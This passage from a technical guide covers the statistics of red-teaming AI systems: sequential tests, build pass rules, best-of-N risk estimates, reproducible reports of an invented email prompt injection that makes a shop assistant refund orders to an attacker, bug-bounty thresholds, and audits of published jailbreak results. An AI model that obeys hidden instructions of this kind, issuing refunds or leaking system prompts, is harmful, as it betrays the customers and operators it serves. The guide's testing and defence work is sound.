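Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0021, 0.0070 and 0.03, and the others are all above 0.05. Bonferroni flags two categories, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Holm's method suits a public claim that a product has become worse in a particular category, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer choosing which categories to investigate.

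No correction helps if the categories are too small. With one attempt per attack on each version, McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.002 unless at least ten attacks have different results on the two versions. A category with eight attacks therefore can't meet the Bonferroni threshold, even if all eight go from never working to always working. The tester should decide in advance which few categories matter and put enough attacks in each.

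### Stopping early

Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly and stopping when it falls below 5% produces too many false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Zhou and colleagues note that a tester who keeps checking is certain to get one eventually.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the modern version as a bet against the hypothesis being tested, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A player who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The tester can therefore check the total after every attempt and raise the alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

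Suppose the shop will accept an attack that works 1% of the time but wants to detect one that works 10% of the time. The tester starts with $1. After each attempt, she multiplies her stake by the probability of the result if the success rate is 10%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. A success multiplies the stake by $0.10/0.01=10$, and a failure multiplies it by $0.90/0.99\approx0.91$. Two successes in the first 18 attempts bring her to at least $20, which triggers the alarm. An attack that works 30% of the time usually triggers it after about seven attempts.

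She can also stop when the stake falls to $0.05, which takes 32 failures in a row. An attack that works at least 10% of the time has at most a 5% chance of bringing the stake that low. A test of fixed size would have needed 29 failures in a row, so being able to stop at any time requires three more attempts here.

This calculation is a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three scenarios, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%, though the paper's introduction gives a reduction of about 50%. The reduction varies with the true rate. A test stops quickly when that rate is far from the limit and slowly when it lies between the two rates the test is meant to distinguish.

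Zhou and colleagues extend the betting method to testers who choose each new input after seeing the earlier results. With this method, testers could sometimes conclude after 20 observations that the system does poorly on some group of inputs. Because the testers look for difficult cases, the data can't show how often the system fails on average.

### A pass rule for automated builds

A build that fails whenever any attack succeeds will often fail by chance, as in the earlier promptfoo example. With 200 attacks that each succeed 1% of the time, 87% of the shop's builds will fail even if the product hasn't changed. Developers soon learn to ignore such a test or rerun it.

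Many teams already rerun flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably on the same code. In ordinary software this is often harmless, because the fault may lie in the test. In a security test, the inconsistency may be the vulnerability. Suppose an attack causes a leak on 30% of attempts, and the test passes if at least one of three runs is clean. The test will pass 97% of the time, but an attacker with three attempts will succeed at least once 66% of the time. The team is measuring how often all *k* attempts leak (the all-of-*k* rate), although the attacker needs only one to leak (the any-of-*k* rate). If reruns are unlimited, the test will eventually pass for any attack that sometimes fails.

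A test can also allow a certain number of successful attacks. If each of 200 attacks has a 1% chance of success, six or more succeed in only 1.6% of builds, so a limit of five rarely causes a false alarm. But if one attack begins to work every time, it adds at most one success to the total, and the build still passes 95% of the time.

A third option is to pass a build only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below a limit. This prevents a build from passing just because the test was small. If an attack fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, so ten attempts can't satisfy a 5% limit. Applying the rule to each of 200 attacks separately would take at least 59 attempts per attack, or 11,800 per build. With 59 attempts, a single success fails the build, which would happen 45% of the time for an attack with a true success rate of 1%.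 Applying the rule to the average over all attacks takes fewer attempts, but the average can stay below the limit even if one attack often succeeds.

A two-stage rule handles this better. The build first runs every attack once, then starts a new sequential test for each attack that succeeded, using the multipliers above. Each stake starts again at $1, and the success that triggered the test does not count. The build fails if any stake reaches $200, a threshold that limits the false-alarm risk to 0.5% per follow-up test. The build clears an attack when its stake falls to $0.05.

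| Rule | Attempts per build | Builds broken if all attacks are at 1% | Builds broken if one attack rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successes allowed | 200 | 87% | 91% |
| Up to five successes allowed | 200 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Up to two reruns of each failed test | about 202 | 0.02% | 2.7% |
| Upper end of interval for the average below 2.5% | 1,000 | 5% | 11% |
| One attempt each, then a sequential follow-up | about 285 | at most 1% | about 30% |

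The two-stage rule still misses the new leak in 70% of builds, because the first attempt often fails. If the leak stays in the code, the rule has a 97% chance of catching it within ten builds. Before a release, the shop can get the same chance in one build by making ten first-stage attempts per attack. About 19 harmless attacks would then need a follow-up, so the alarm threshold should rise to $2,000 to keep false alarms near 1%. The whole run would take roughly 2,800 attempts.

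Some tests will reach the end of their budget without a clear pass or fail. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict for these, "inconclusive". The shop could let developers continue working on an inconclusive build but not release it. Without that verdict, a team under time pressure will probably count an unfinished test as a pass.

The 1% limit in this example is a choice about acceptable risk. If an attack could transfer a customer's money, one success confirmed by the payment records should block the release, however rare. A limit above zero makes sense for less serious outcomes, or while a person checks whether the judge was wrong.

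### Predicting many attempts from few

A determined attacker may make thousands of attempts, more than most testers can run for every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict from 100 attempts per request how often at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed.

Estimating each request's success probability from the 100 attempts and putting it into the any-of-*k* formula underestimates the risk. A request that works 0.2% of the time has an 82% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. When that happens, the estimated chance of success is zero for any number of attempts, but the request actually has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

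Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities of all requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They fit the curve to the number of successes for each request, which lets the requests with no successes have small probabilities above zero. If $A_n$ is the measured any-of-*n* rate, their main formula predicts the rate for a larger number of attempts *N* as

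$$A_N\approx 1-(1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 75% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4. With ten times as many attempts, the share that never succeeds shrinks from 25% to $25\%\times0.1^{0.4}$, or about 10%, so the predicted any-of-1,000 rate is 90%. A larger $\alpha$ makes the rate rise faster. (The paper states the opposite in one passage, but its formula is unambiguous.)

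The parameter also explains why the ranking of attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that added a machine-written suffix beat random changes to letters and capitals on a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the suffix attack.

Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests on all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They collected 10,000 attempts per request for each combination so they could compare their predictions with measured rates. With 100 attempts per request, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its detailed results support the larger figure. The largest error was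 6.05 points, when the predicted rate was 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

The predictions were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in only two. Underestimating is the worse error in a security test, so a tester should treat the prediction as a probable underestimate. The paper's confidence interval only partly solves this problem, because it accounts for uncertainty in $\alpha$ but not in the measured any-of-*n* rate. With 159 requests and a measured rate of 75%, that rate alone has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points when generalised to similar requests.

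Feng and colleagues also tested how to divide a fixed number of attempts. With about 800 in total, using 80 requests ten times each gave an average error of 3.0 points, slightly better than 40 requests with 20 attempts or 159 with five. With about 8,000, the split made almost no difference. (The paper labels these totals 8,000 and 80,000, but its numbers of requests and attempts multiply to a tenth of that.)

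The Beta curve fit nine of the twelve combinations acceptably. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline results or too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded. The basic model also assumes that every request will eventually succeed, so its prediction approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true rate levels off below 100%. The paper extends the model to include a separate share of unbreakable requests, but a short test can't measure that share well. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 13 scenarios each had no successes in 200 attempts. Each could be unbreakable or have a success probability of up to 1.5%.

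The main results extrapolate only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000, and the study includes no frontier model. Like the any-of-*k* formula, the prediction doesn't apply to an attacker that learns from refusals. The judges' false positives can also inflate the measured rates. Before relying on a prediction, a tester should run all *N* attempts on a random sample of requests, have a person check the successes, and compare the result with the forecast.

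## Reporting a finding so that others can confirm it

If an attack works 15% of the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing it fail every time. A report therefore has to contain everything the developer needs to repeat the attack, including how many attempts to make.

### A filled-in report

Suppose the emailed refund attack on the shop's assistant succeeds in 6 of 40 attempts. All the details below are invented.

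| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden text in a customer's email causes the assistant to refund another customer's order to the sender's account |
| Target and date | Assistant 4.2 on the staging server, model snapshot example-model-2026-09-14, tested 3 November 2026, 09:10–11:40 UTC |
| System prompt and settings | Prompt file attached (hash 7c1e…), temperature 0.7, at most 12 steps, production input filter on |
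| Tools | Mock email reader 2.3, order search 1.8 and refund tool 3.1; harness 1.4 |
| Starting state | Database copy attached (hash e052…), empty memory, clock fixed at 1 November |
| Attack | One email, attached as a file (hash a94f…), the same in every attempt |
| Origin | Found by an automated search that tried 25 emails; the attempt that found it is not in the count |
| Attempts | 43 started, 3 timed out, 40 completed |
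| Result | 6 successes, 15% (95% interval 7% to 29%) |
| Control | 40 runs without the hidden text: no wrong refunds, customer's request completed in 38 |
| Judge | Code that flags refunds to an account not on the order; two people read all 40 traces and found no false alarms or misses |
| Traces | All 43, including the timeouts |
| Impact | Up to $200 per email, with no staff approval and no alert; the sender needs no account |
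| To confirm | Make at least 42 fresh attempts |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code. The developer can use it to check that she has exactly the email the tester sent. Web forms and mail programs often alter line breaks or remove invisible characters, and the attack may depend on these. The versions, settings and hashes belong in a manifest that the harness can load, so that nobody has to retype them.

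The last row of the table uses the lower end of the interval. If the true rate is 15%, 19 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, but if it is 7%, the developer needs 42.

One success confirms that the attack is possible. To confirm the rate, the developer has to compare her count with the tester's, using a method that the two should agree on in advance. If she gets 2 successes in 40, the results are compatible, because two batches from the same system would differ by at least that much about 26% of the time. If she gets none in 40, two batches from the same system would differ by at least that much less than 3% of the time. She should then look for differences between the two set-ups before she rejects the report.

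A tester who attacks a commercial product from outside can't report the model snapshot, the system prompt or the settings. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* partly solves this by asking for the conversation ID, which the tester gets by typing "/id" in the chat. Microsoft can then presumably find the conversation in its own logs, along with the settings the tester couldn't see. The company's general bounty terms also ask for the product version numbers the tester used. If a product shows neither a conversation ID nor a version number, the tester should give the account and the exact time of each attempt.

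### What AI bug bounties accept

A vendor's bug bounty rules define what it accepts as a finding. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March with a minimum success rate for third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent or leaks the victim's data. The attack must be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". Other harmful actions by an agent must involve plausible and material harm, but the announcement gives no minimum success rate for them.

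| Programme | What a report has to show | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | At least 50% reproducibility for third-party prompt injection; jailbreaks are out of scope | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI security bounty | A security vulnerability; a reproducible demonstration can earn a bonus | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, more in exceptional cases |
| OpenAI bio bounty | A universal jailbreak | $50,000, with smaller awards for partial success |
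| Microsoft Copilot bounty | A vulnerability that is reproducible on the latest, fully patched version, with no minimum rate | $100 to $30,000 |

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the $7,500 is for severe issues that are consistently reproducible and come with clear steps for fixing them. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* also lists consistent reproducibility as a condition for issues in general. Neither article defines "consistently", so a researcher with a severe flaw outside the prompt-injection category can't tell from them whether a 30% reproduction rate would be enough.

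OpenAI applies a different test in its bio bounty, paying for a universal jailbreak, which generally means one that works across a range of forbidden requests. An attack could meet that standard and still need several tries on each request.

In the other programmes, a good demonstration affects the payment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates its impact. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports a 15% bonus for such a demonstration.

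The difference is much larger at Microsoft, which pays $3,000 for an incomplete report on a critical code-injection flaw in Copilot and $30,000 for a complete one. At a live event for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, it offered $10,000 even for a low-quality report of the same kind.

Microsoft normally pays nothing for a leak of part of a system prompt, or for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, even if the attack works every time. The shop's staff discount code is in its system prompt, so a comparable leak from Copilot would probably earn nothing.

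Google launched a separate AI programme in October 2025 with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* puts the maximum at $30,000. It lists two qualifying examples, both defined by the harm they do: an indirect prompt injection that causes Google Home to unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

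### Is a 50% threshold a good rule?

A minimum success rate reduces the time reviewers need to confirm an attack. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a reviewer needs five attempts for an attack that works half the time and 149 for one that works 2% of the time. If each attempt on a browser agent takes three minutes, the first attack takes 15 minutes to check and the second takes more than seven hours. The minimum also gives researchers a reason to make an unreliable attack work more often before they report it. This usually makes the cause easier to find, but users stay exposed in the meantime.

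But the 50% threshold has little to do with how much damage an attack can do. If an attacker sends the shop 1,000 emails and 2% of them produce a $200 refund, the shop loses about $4,000. Another attack might reveal a customer's first name 60% of the time, and only that attack would meet the threshold. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who needs just one success has an 87% chance of getting it within 100 attempts. The one vulnerable scenario in Anthropic's computer-use test, where attacks worked about 7.5% of the time, would also fall far below the threshold.

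The rule is also imprecise because OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the number of attempts. The table shows how often an attack would succeed at least five times in ten attempts.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching 50% in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 95% |

If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, a researcher who runs five batches of ten attempts and reports only the best batch has a 56% chance of reporting a success rate of at least 50%. Showing with reasonable confidence that the true rate is above 50% would take about 15 successes in 20 attempts, with the number of attempts fixed beforehand.

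Vendors have good reason to worry about receiving too many reports. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme on 1 October because of a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, had ended their bounty in January. Kara Sprague, who runs the bug bounty platform HackerOne, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that valid AI vulnerability reports also rose, by 222%.

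The Google and curl cases mostly concern ordinary software and reports that were wrong, so they show that reviewers' time is scarce, but not how many chance results a lower threshold would let in. Such results are easy to produce. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, an automated scan with 10,000 failed attempts yields about 100 false findings. Agents also make mistakes without any attack. If the shop's assistant sends 1% of refunds to the wrong account anyway, a useless attack has a 63% chance of appearing to work at least once in 100 attempts.

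A tester can rule out this kind of coincidence by putting a unique marker in the attack, such as a long, randomly chosen account number. If the assistant then sends money to that account, the hidden text must have caused it, so one success proves the flaw exists. A dishonest or careless researcher could still submit an invented trace, so the vendor should check the conversation in its own logs. The vendor could then accept severe findings at any success rate and keep a minimum rate for minor ones. Reviewers would no longer have to reproduce by hand an attack that works 2% of the time before taking it seriously.

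### Severity scores

Much of the software industry scores flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor answers multiple-choice questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The assessor never gives a probability of success. The closest question in version 3.1 is about attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

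The choice between low and high complexity can change a flaw's severity band. If anyone can exploit a flaw over the internet without a victim's help, and it lets them change any data but not read it or shut the system down, it scores 7.5 ("high") with low complexity and 5.9 ("medium") with high complexity. There is no setting between low and high complexity. One assessor might rate an attack that succeeds 40% of the time as high complexity because it often fails, and another might rate it as low because five tries are almost always enough. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time could get the same score as one that succeeds 40% of the time. Version 4.0 adds a question about attack requirements, which covers attacks that may need several launches against one target, but it also allows only a yes or no answer.

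Vendors' own scales leave more to judgment. Microsoft rates AI flaws by type and impact, and also considers how easy they are to exploit. The bounty platform Bugcrowd gives each class of flaw a default priority. The default for a model with more permissions than intended is P2, the second-highest level. Red Hat uses technical analysis to rate flaws in the AI models it supplies on a four-point scale, and doesn't change the rating if someone later releases an exploit.

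Red Hat's approach suggests keeping the success rate out of the severity score. The rate applies to one attack on one date, and a better-worded email could raise it from 2% to 60% while the flaw stays the same. A report can instead give the severity of a successful attack alongside the success rate, with the rate's uncertainty interval and date. Readers can then work out the risk from an attacker who makes one attempt or a thousand.

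For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends ranking findings by how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. It also lets the assessor consider detection, because a successful attack may be an acceptable risk if it triggers an alert and the response is fast enough. At the shop, a refund that staff can cancel within an hour is much less serious than one that leaves the bank immediately.

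### Vulnerability identifiers

A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for a software flaw. People use it to refer to the same flaw and to find out which versions to replace. That works for software that people install, because a given version either contains the faulty code or doesn't.

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other flaws in model behaviour from its CVE policy. It usually assigns CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but generally not to problems on its own servers. A prompt injection that works only against a hosted OpenAI product will therefore usually have no CVE identifier, however often it succeeds.

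Without an identifier, two researchers may not realise that they have found the same weakness, and customers have no standard place to check whether the vendor has fixed it. The tester can number the report and cite that number with the hash of the attack and the dates of the test. The hash won't match if a second researcher words the same attack differently, so the report should also describe the technique and the route into the system.

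### Confirming a fix

Dullien, a security researcher at OpenAI, observes in the talk *An age of experimentation* (2026) that build pipelines test something once to see whether it still behaves as it did last time, and that randomness disrupts this. So if the shop's refund attack fails once after a repair, that doesn't confirm that the repair worked.

Suppose the repaired assistant resists all 40 attempts in a new batch. Since 6 of 40 attempts succeeded before the repair, this is fair evidence that the success rate has fallen. But the true rate could still be as high as 7%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 attempts without a success. The developer should choose the acceptable rate before the retest, because they may otherwise be tempted to settle for whatever rate the first batch without a success supports.

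She should also rerun the attack on the old version, alternating between it and the repaired one. If the attack now fails on both, the model provider may have changed something, or the harness may no longer be delivering the email. She can attribute the failure to the repair only if the attack still works on the old version.

For attacks on classifiers and similar systems, the OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to add protections and repeat the test until it passes. This is reasonable if the same input always gives the same result, but when a system's answers vary, every retest is another chance to pass by luck. If an attack works 10% of the time and the developer makes five repairs that have no effect, retesting after each with ten attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one retest will show no successful attacks.

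The developer can prevent this by making each retest stricter than the last. To rule out a rate of 10%, she could require 36 clean attempts after the first repair, 42 after the second and 49 after the third. The limit on the chance of a false pass starts at 2.5% and halves with each retest, so the total chance stays below 5% however many repairs she tries.

Even hundreds of failed attacks with the original email show only that this email no longer works. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment that tested retrained models against new attacks. Researchers attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, then retrained one copy on the 7,132 successful attacks from PISmith and another on the 4,282 from RL-Hammer. Against three attacks that neither copy had seen, the copy trained on more attacks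 did worse. In the worst case, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

The test was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them. The difference of eight tasks is therefore uncertain, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute the difference partly to repetition, because an attack tool that finds one working trick tends to reword it for later tasks. Both copies still had weaknesses after training on thousands of attacks, so a developer should retest with different techniques as well as different wordings.

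She also needs attackers that adapt. The same researchers built a defence called PIPETTE, which trains an agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on average. When attackers could rewrite their text about 250 times, they succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. A retest with only ready-made attacks would have missed most of those weaknesses.

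The retest should also include ordinary tasks, because an agent that refuses everything passes any security test. Under one attack, the PromptGuard filter blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16% of the time. The model trained with PIPETTE completed 65% of tasks when not under attack, up from 62% before training.

Conventional flaws in the code around a model can also survive a repair. TechRadar reports that security researchers at 1Password tested patches written by AI and found that 49.3% left open at least one existing route to the flaw. A developer who replays only the reporter's proof of concept could miss such a route, even if the code behaves the same way every time.

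### What current guidance asks for

Very little of the published guidance is binding, and the guidance on repeated runs is vague.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), from the European standards body ETSI, treats repeated testing most formally. It is a technical report that describes methods and imposes no duties. It identifies two difficulties that ordinary software testing largely avoids: systems can behave differently at different times, and testers don't know all the correct outputs in advance. It includes statistical and probabilistic oracles among the ways to reach a verdict. A statistical oracle checks whether a property of a whole set of outputs, such as the share of leaks, stays within a limit.

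The report was written with a different kind of system in mind, however. It attributes changing answers to systems that keep learning while they run, but a language model's answers can vary even when its weights are fixed. Most of the report's attack methods are for adversarial examples. Its criteria for when to stop testing concern properties of a neural network, such as how much a small change in the input can change the output, and can't be used to decide how many times to attempt a prompt injection.

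A newer ETSI document, EN 304 223, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, explains that it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An organisation that claims to meet the standard has to

- publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities;
- test AI systems before release, and again before deployment if it operates them;
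- treat major updates as new releases for security purposes;
- keep logs that help it investigate problems.

The standard encourages using independent testers. It isn't a legal requirement in itself, though Woolslayer expects it to influence regulators, auditors and buyers. A buyer could make it binding on a supplier through a contract. Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells the kind of testing that the standard encourages. He mentions no minimum number of repeats or acceptable success rate.

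OWASP's guidance is voluntary, but it is the most useful for someone planning a test. For prompt injection, the AI Exchange tells testers to run the test several times, though it doesn't specify a number, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. It also calls for a rerun after every fix, at least one run before deployment and regular runs after that. A test fails if the harm would be unacceptable given how likely an attacker is to use the input, and the tester should assume that attackers already know about it. The AI Exchange doesn't set a fixed percentage for failure.

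The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (20 October 2026) divides red teaming into eight phases, from planning to reporting and remediation. It emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

A contract that only requires testing "in line with OWASP" or "to EN 304 223" therefore lets a supplier make three attempts per attack and call the result a pass. The buyer should add to the contract the number of attempts per attack, the highest acceptable attack success rate for each kind of harm, and the number of clean attempts required after a repair.

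## Checking published results with open code and data

A buyer who receives a supplier's test results, or a tester who wants to build on a published attack, can check the results by recomputing the figures from the saved verdicts, judging the saved replies again, or rerunning the attacks.

| Check | What it needs | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute | The verdict on every attempt, and the formulas | Wrong totals, denominators or intervals | A judge that was wrong |
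| Rejudge | Every prompt and reply (for agents, the full traces) and a written definition of success | Judging errors, attacks that never reached the target | A result that depended on luck or on an undocumented setting |
| Rerun | The attacks, the harness, the same target version and its settings | Chance results, missing steps in the instructions | Faults in the harness or judge that both teams use |

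For the shop's refund attack, recomputing means counting 6 successes in 40 rows, which takes a minute. Rejudging means reading 40 traces. Rerunning requires the staging server, the mock tools and the saved database. It makes sense to start with recomputing, which takes the least work and gives the result that is easiest to interpret. If a recomputed total differs from the published one, somebody made a mistake, whereas a different rate in a rerun could be due to chance, a changed model or a difference between the set-ups.

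### Recomputing the AVISE results

The AVISE framework from the University of Oulu is a good example because Lempinen and colleagues published the code, the report files and a table of verdicts on every case. They selected 25 multi-turn jailbreaks from an earlier study's 560 and tried them on nine open-weight models. The harness sent the prepared messages unchanged in one condition, while in the other a small attacker model could rewrite every message after the first to fit the target's last answer. That model, Ministral 3 3B, also judged the final replies. The researchers then checked all 450 conversations themselves.

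The counts below come from adding up the case-by-case verdicts. Each model faced 25 attacks per condition.

| Model | Unchanged: judge | Unchanged: people | Adapted: judge | Adapted: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9 | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9 | 8 | 17 | 16 |
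| Qwen 3.5 35B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 13 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total of 225 | 60 (27%) | 19 (8%) | 113 (50%) | 108 (48%) |

Adapting the messages roughly doubled the success rate by the judge's count, but raised it almost sixfold by the human count. For Qwen 3.5 and both Nemotron models, the judge counted fewer successes with adaptation than without, while the people counted more. The two counts also differ on which model is weakest against the unchanged messages. The judge flagged Nemotron 3 Nano in 13 cases, but only one of those verdicts was right.

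The judge's 92% accuracy, which Lempinen and colleagues report in their abstract, applies to conversations with adapted messages. Without adaptation, the judge was right 79% of the time, and only 16 of its 60 positive verdicts were correct. A judge that called every unadapted attempt a failure would have been right 92% of the time. Lempinen and colleagues explain that the unadapted conversations drifted off topic and that they had written the judge's instructions for adapted ones. A tester who corrected the unadapted success rate with error rates from the adapted condition would get 20% instead of 8%.

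Recomputing also reveals small errors that don't affect the main finding. The paper's summary table lists eight flagged cases for Qwen 3 32B without adaptation, but the case-by-case table has nine. The text gives human-confirmed success rates of 7% and 47%, while the tables give 8% and 48%. The 7% apparently leaves out three successes that the judge missed. The printed formula for the Wilson interval is missing its squares. For 17 successes in 25 attempts, it would give 36% to 97%, but the paper reports the correct interval of 48% to 83%, so the software evidently used the right formula.

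A more serious limitation is that each condition ran only once, although the paper argues for repeated runs. AVISE's sample report includes a warning that 25 runs are fewer than the suggested 100. For Llama 3.1, the rise from 0 to 16 successes is far too large to be due to chance. For Nemotron 3 Nano, six cases succeeded only with adaptation and two only without it. A split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time if adaptation made no difference.

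The 25 cases also cover only six subjects. With adaptation, attacks about cleaning up a crime scene succeeded in 7 of 45 conversations, and all other attacks succeeded in 101 of 180. The published intervals treat the cases as independent, so they are probably too narrow for any claim about similar attacks.

Another team could now rejudge the conversations without seeing the first verdicts, which would be worthwhile because some replies are hard to classify. For example, a model may explain how to detect a crime and include details that would help someone commit it. The team could also rerun the test, since the weights are open and the paper lists each model's sampling settings. The list includes no seed, so a rerun should give similar rates but not the same verdict in every case.

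### Code that no longer runs

Most published results are harder to check. In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe trying to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit for checking how well image classifiers resist altered images. They had to use a version of Python that current systems no longer supply, correct one package by hand, and find an older computer with the type of graphics card used in the original study. Even then, one command exhausted the computer's memory and requested 18.5 GB on a card with 8 GB. They eventually got 16 of the tests to run.

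Moulton and colleagues compared five published accuracy figures for a network that reads handwritten digits with reproduced ones. Three nearly matched, but one fell from 83% to 78% and another from 36% to 28%. They treat these drops as a failure of reproducibility. However, the reproduced figures are all whole percentages, so each may come from only 100 images. If so, the margins of error would be about 7 and 9 points, and chance could explain both drops.

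*From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, August 2026) is a broader audit of 104 papers in which language models or agents reproduce known software flaws or test exploits for them. Code or data was publicly available for 59 of the papers, and Chen ran a sample of 18 of these. Ten completed their declared workflow without changes, and another completed it after a small repair. If that sample is typical, about a third of the 104 papers have code that still runs.

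Common causes of failure were a missing list of required packages and dependence on outside services or datasets. Two repositories disappeared between Chen's first check and the download because they used temporary links for anonymous peer review. A tester can avoid that problem by putting the files in a permanent archive, as Lempinen and colleagues did. A container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, prevents many version conflicts, but it can't supply an old graphics card or a retired model.

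### Code that runs without proving the claim

Chen also ran a benchmark of 102 known software flaws, each with a script meant to trigger the flaw and detect success. In 58 cases, the flaw named in the script did not match the one named on its folder.

Chen took 30 cases that had produced a sign of success and reran each case's script against a version of the software in which the flaw should have been fixed. The sign still appeared in 20. One script, for example, crashed the encryption library OpenSSL by passing it an empty value, which crashes any version. A comment in the script describes this as simulating the vulnerability. Another script made the opposite error, recording a failure when the attack had worked, because it looked for a file that the attack never created.

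Chen tried harmless input in 19 cases, and the sign of success still appeared in 7 of them. Only 2 cases in the whole benchmark passed every check.

These exploratory results come from one author and one benchmark, so two-thirds is not an estimate for the field. Some of the 20 may also have been wrongly counted against the scripts. Chen notes that the old package sources used for some of the repaired versions contained no fix, so those versions may still have had the flaw.

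The scripts concern ordinary software, but the same controls work for attacks on AI systems. The shop's report already includes a control with an ordinary email, and the developer could add another by sending the refund email to a copy of the assistant that has no refund tool. If the harness records a successful attack in either test, it is measuring something other than whether the attack worked, and a rerun without these controls would repeat the error.

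There is less evidence about whether published code for attacks on agents works. Baek and colleagues reviewed 22 studies in September 2026, but they included only studies that had released at least one public artifact, so the review can't show how common such releases are. They did not treat a released artifact as proof that a result is reproducible. Their categories are code, attack prompts, test data and evaluation scripts, with no separate category for saved replies and traces, which are needed to recompute or rejudge results.

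The studies also measure different things. One tested whether an attacker who intercepted messages could change the agents' answers, and found that agents passing messages along a chain were particularly vulnerable. Another tested whether one agent could extract personal data from another, and found that chains leaked relatively little. Both findings can be right, so neither is a failed replication of the other. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, so a buyer of a defence has few results to check.

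### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Research on image classifiers offers the clearest case of an open, standard attack overturning published claims. By 2020, researchers had published many defences against adversarial examples, and others had broken many of them. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the existing testing guidelines could evaluate their defences incorrectly. To address this, they built AutoAttack, a program that needs no tuning.

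The usual attack at the time was projected gradient descent. It changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error *L*:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\left(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})\right)$$

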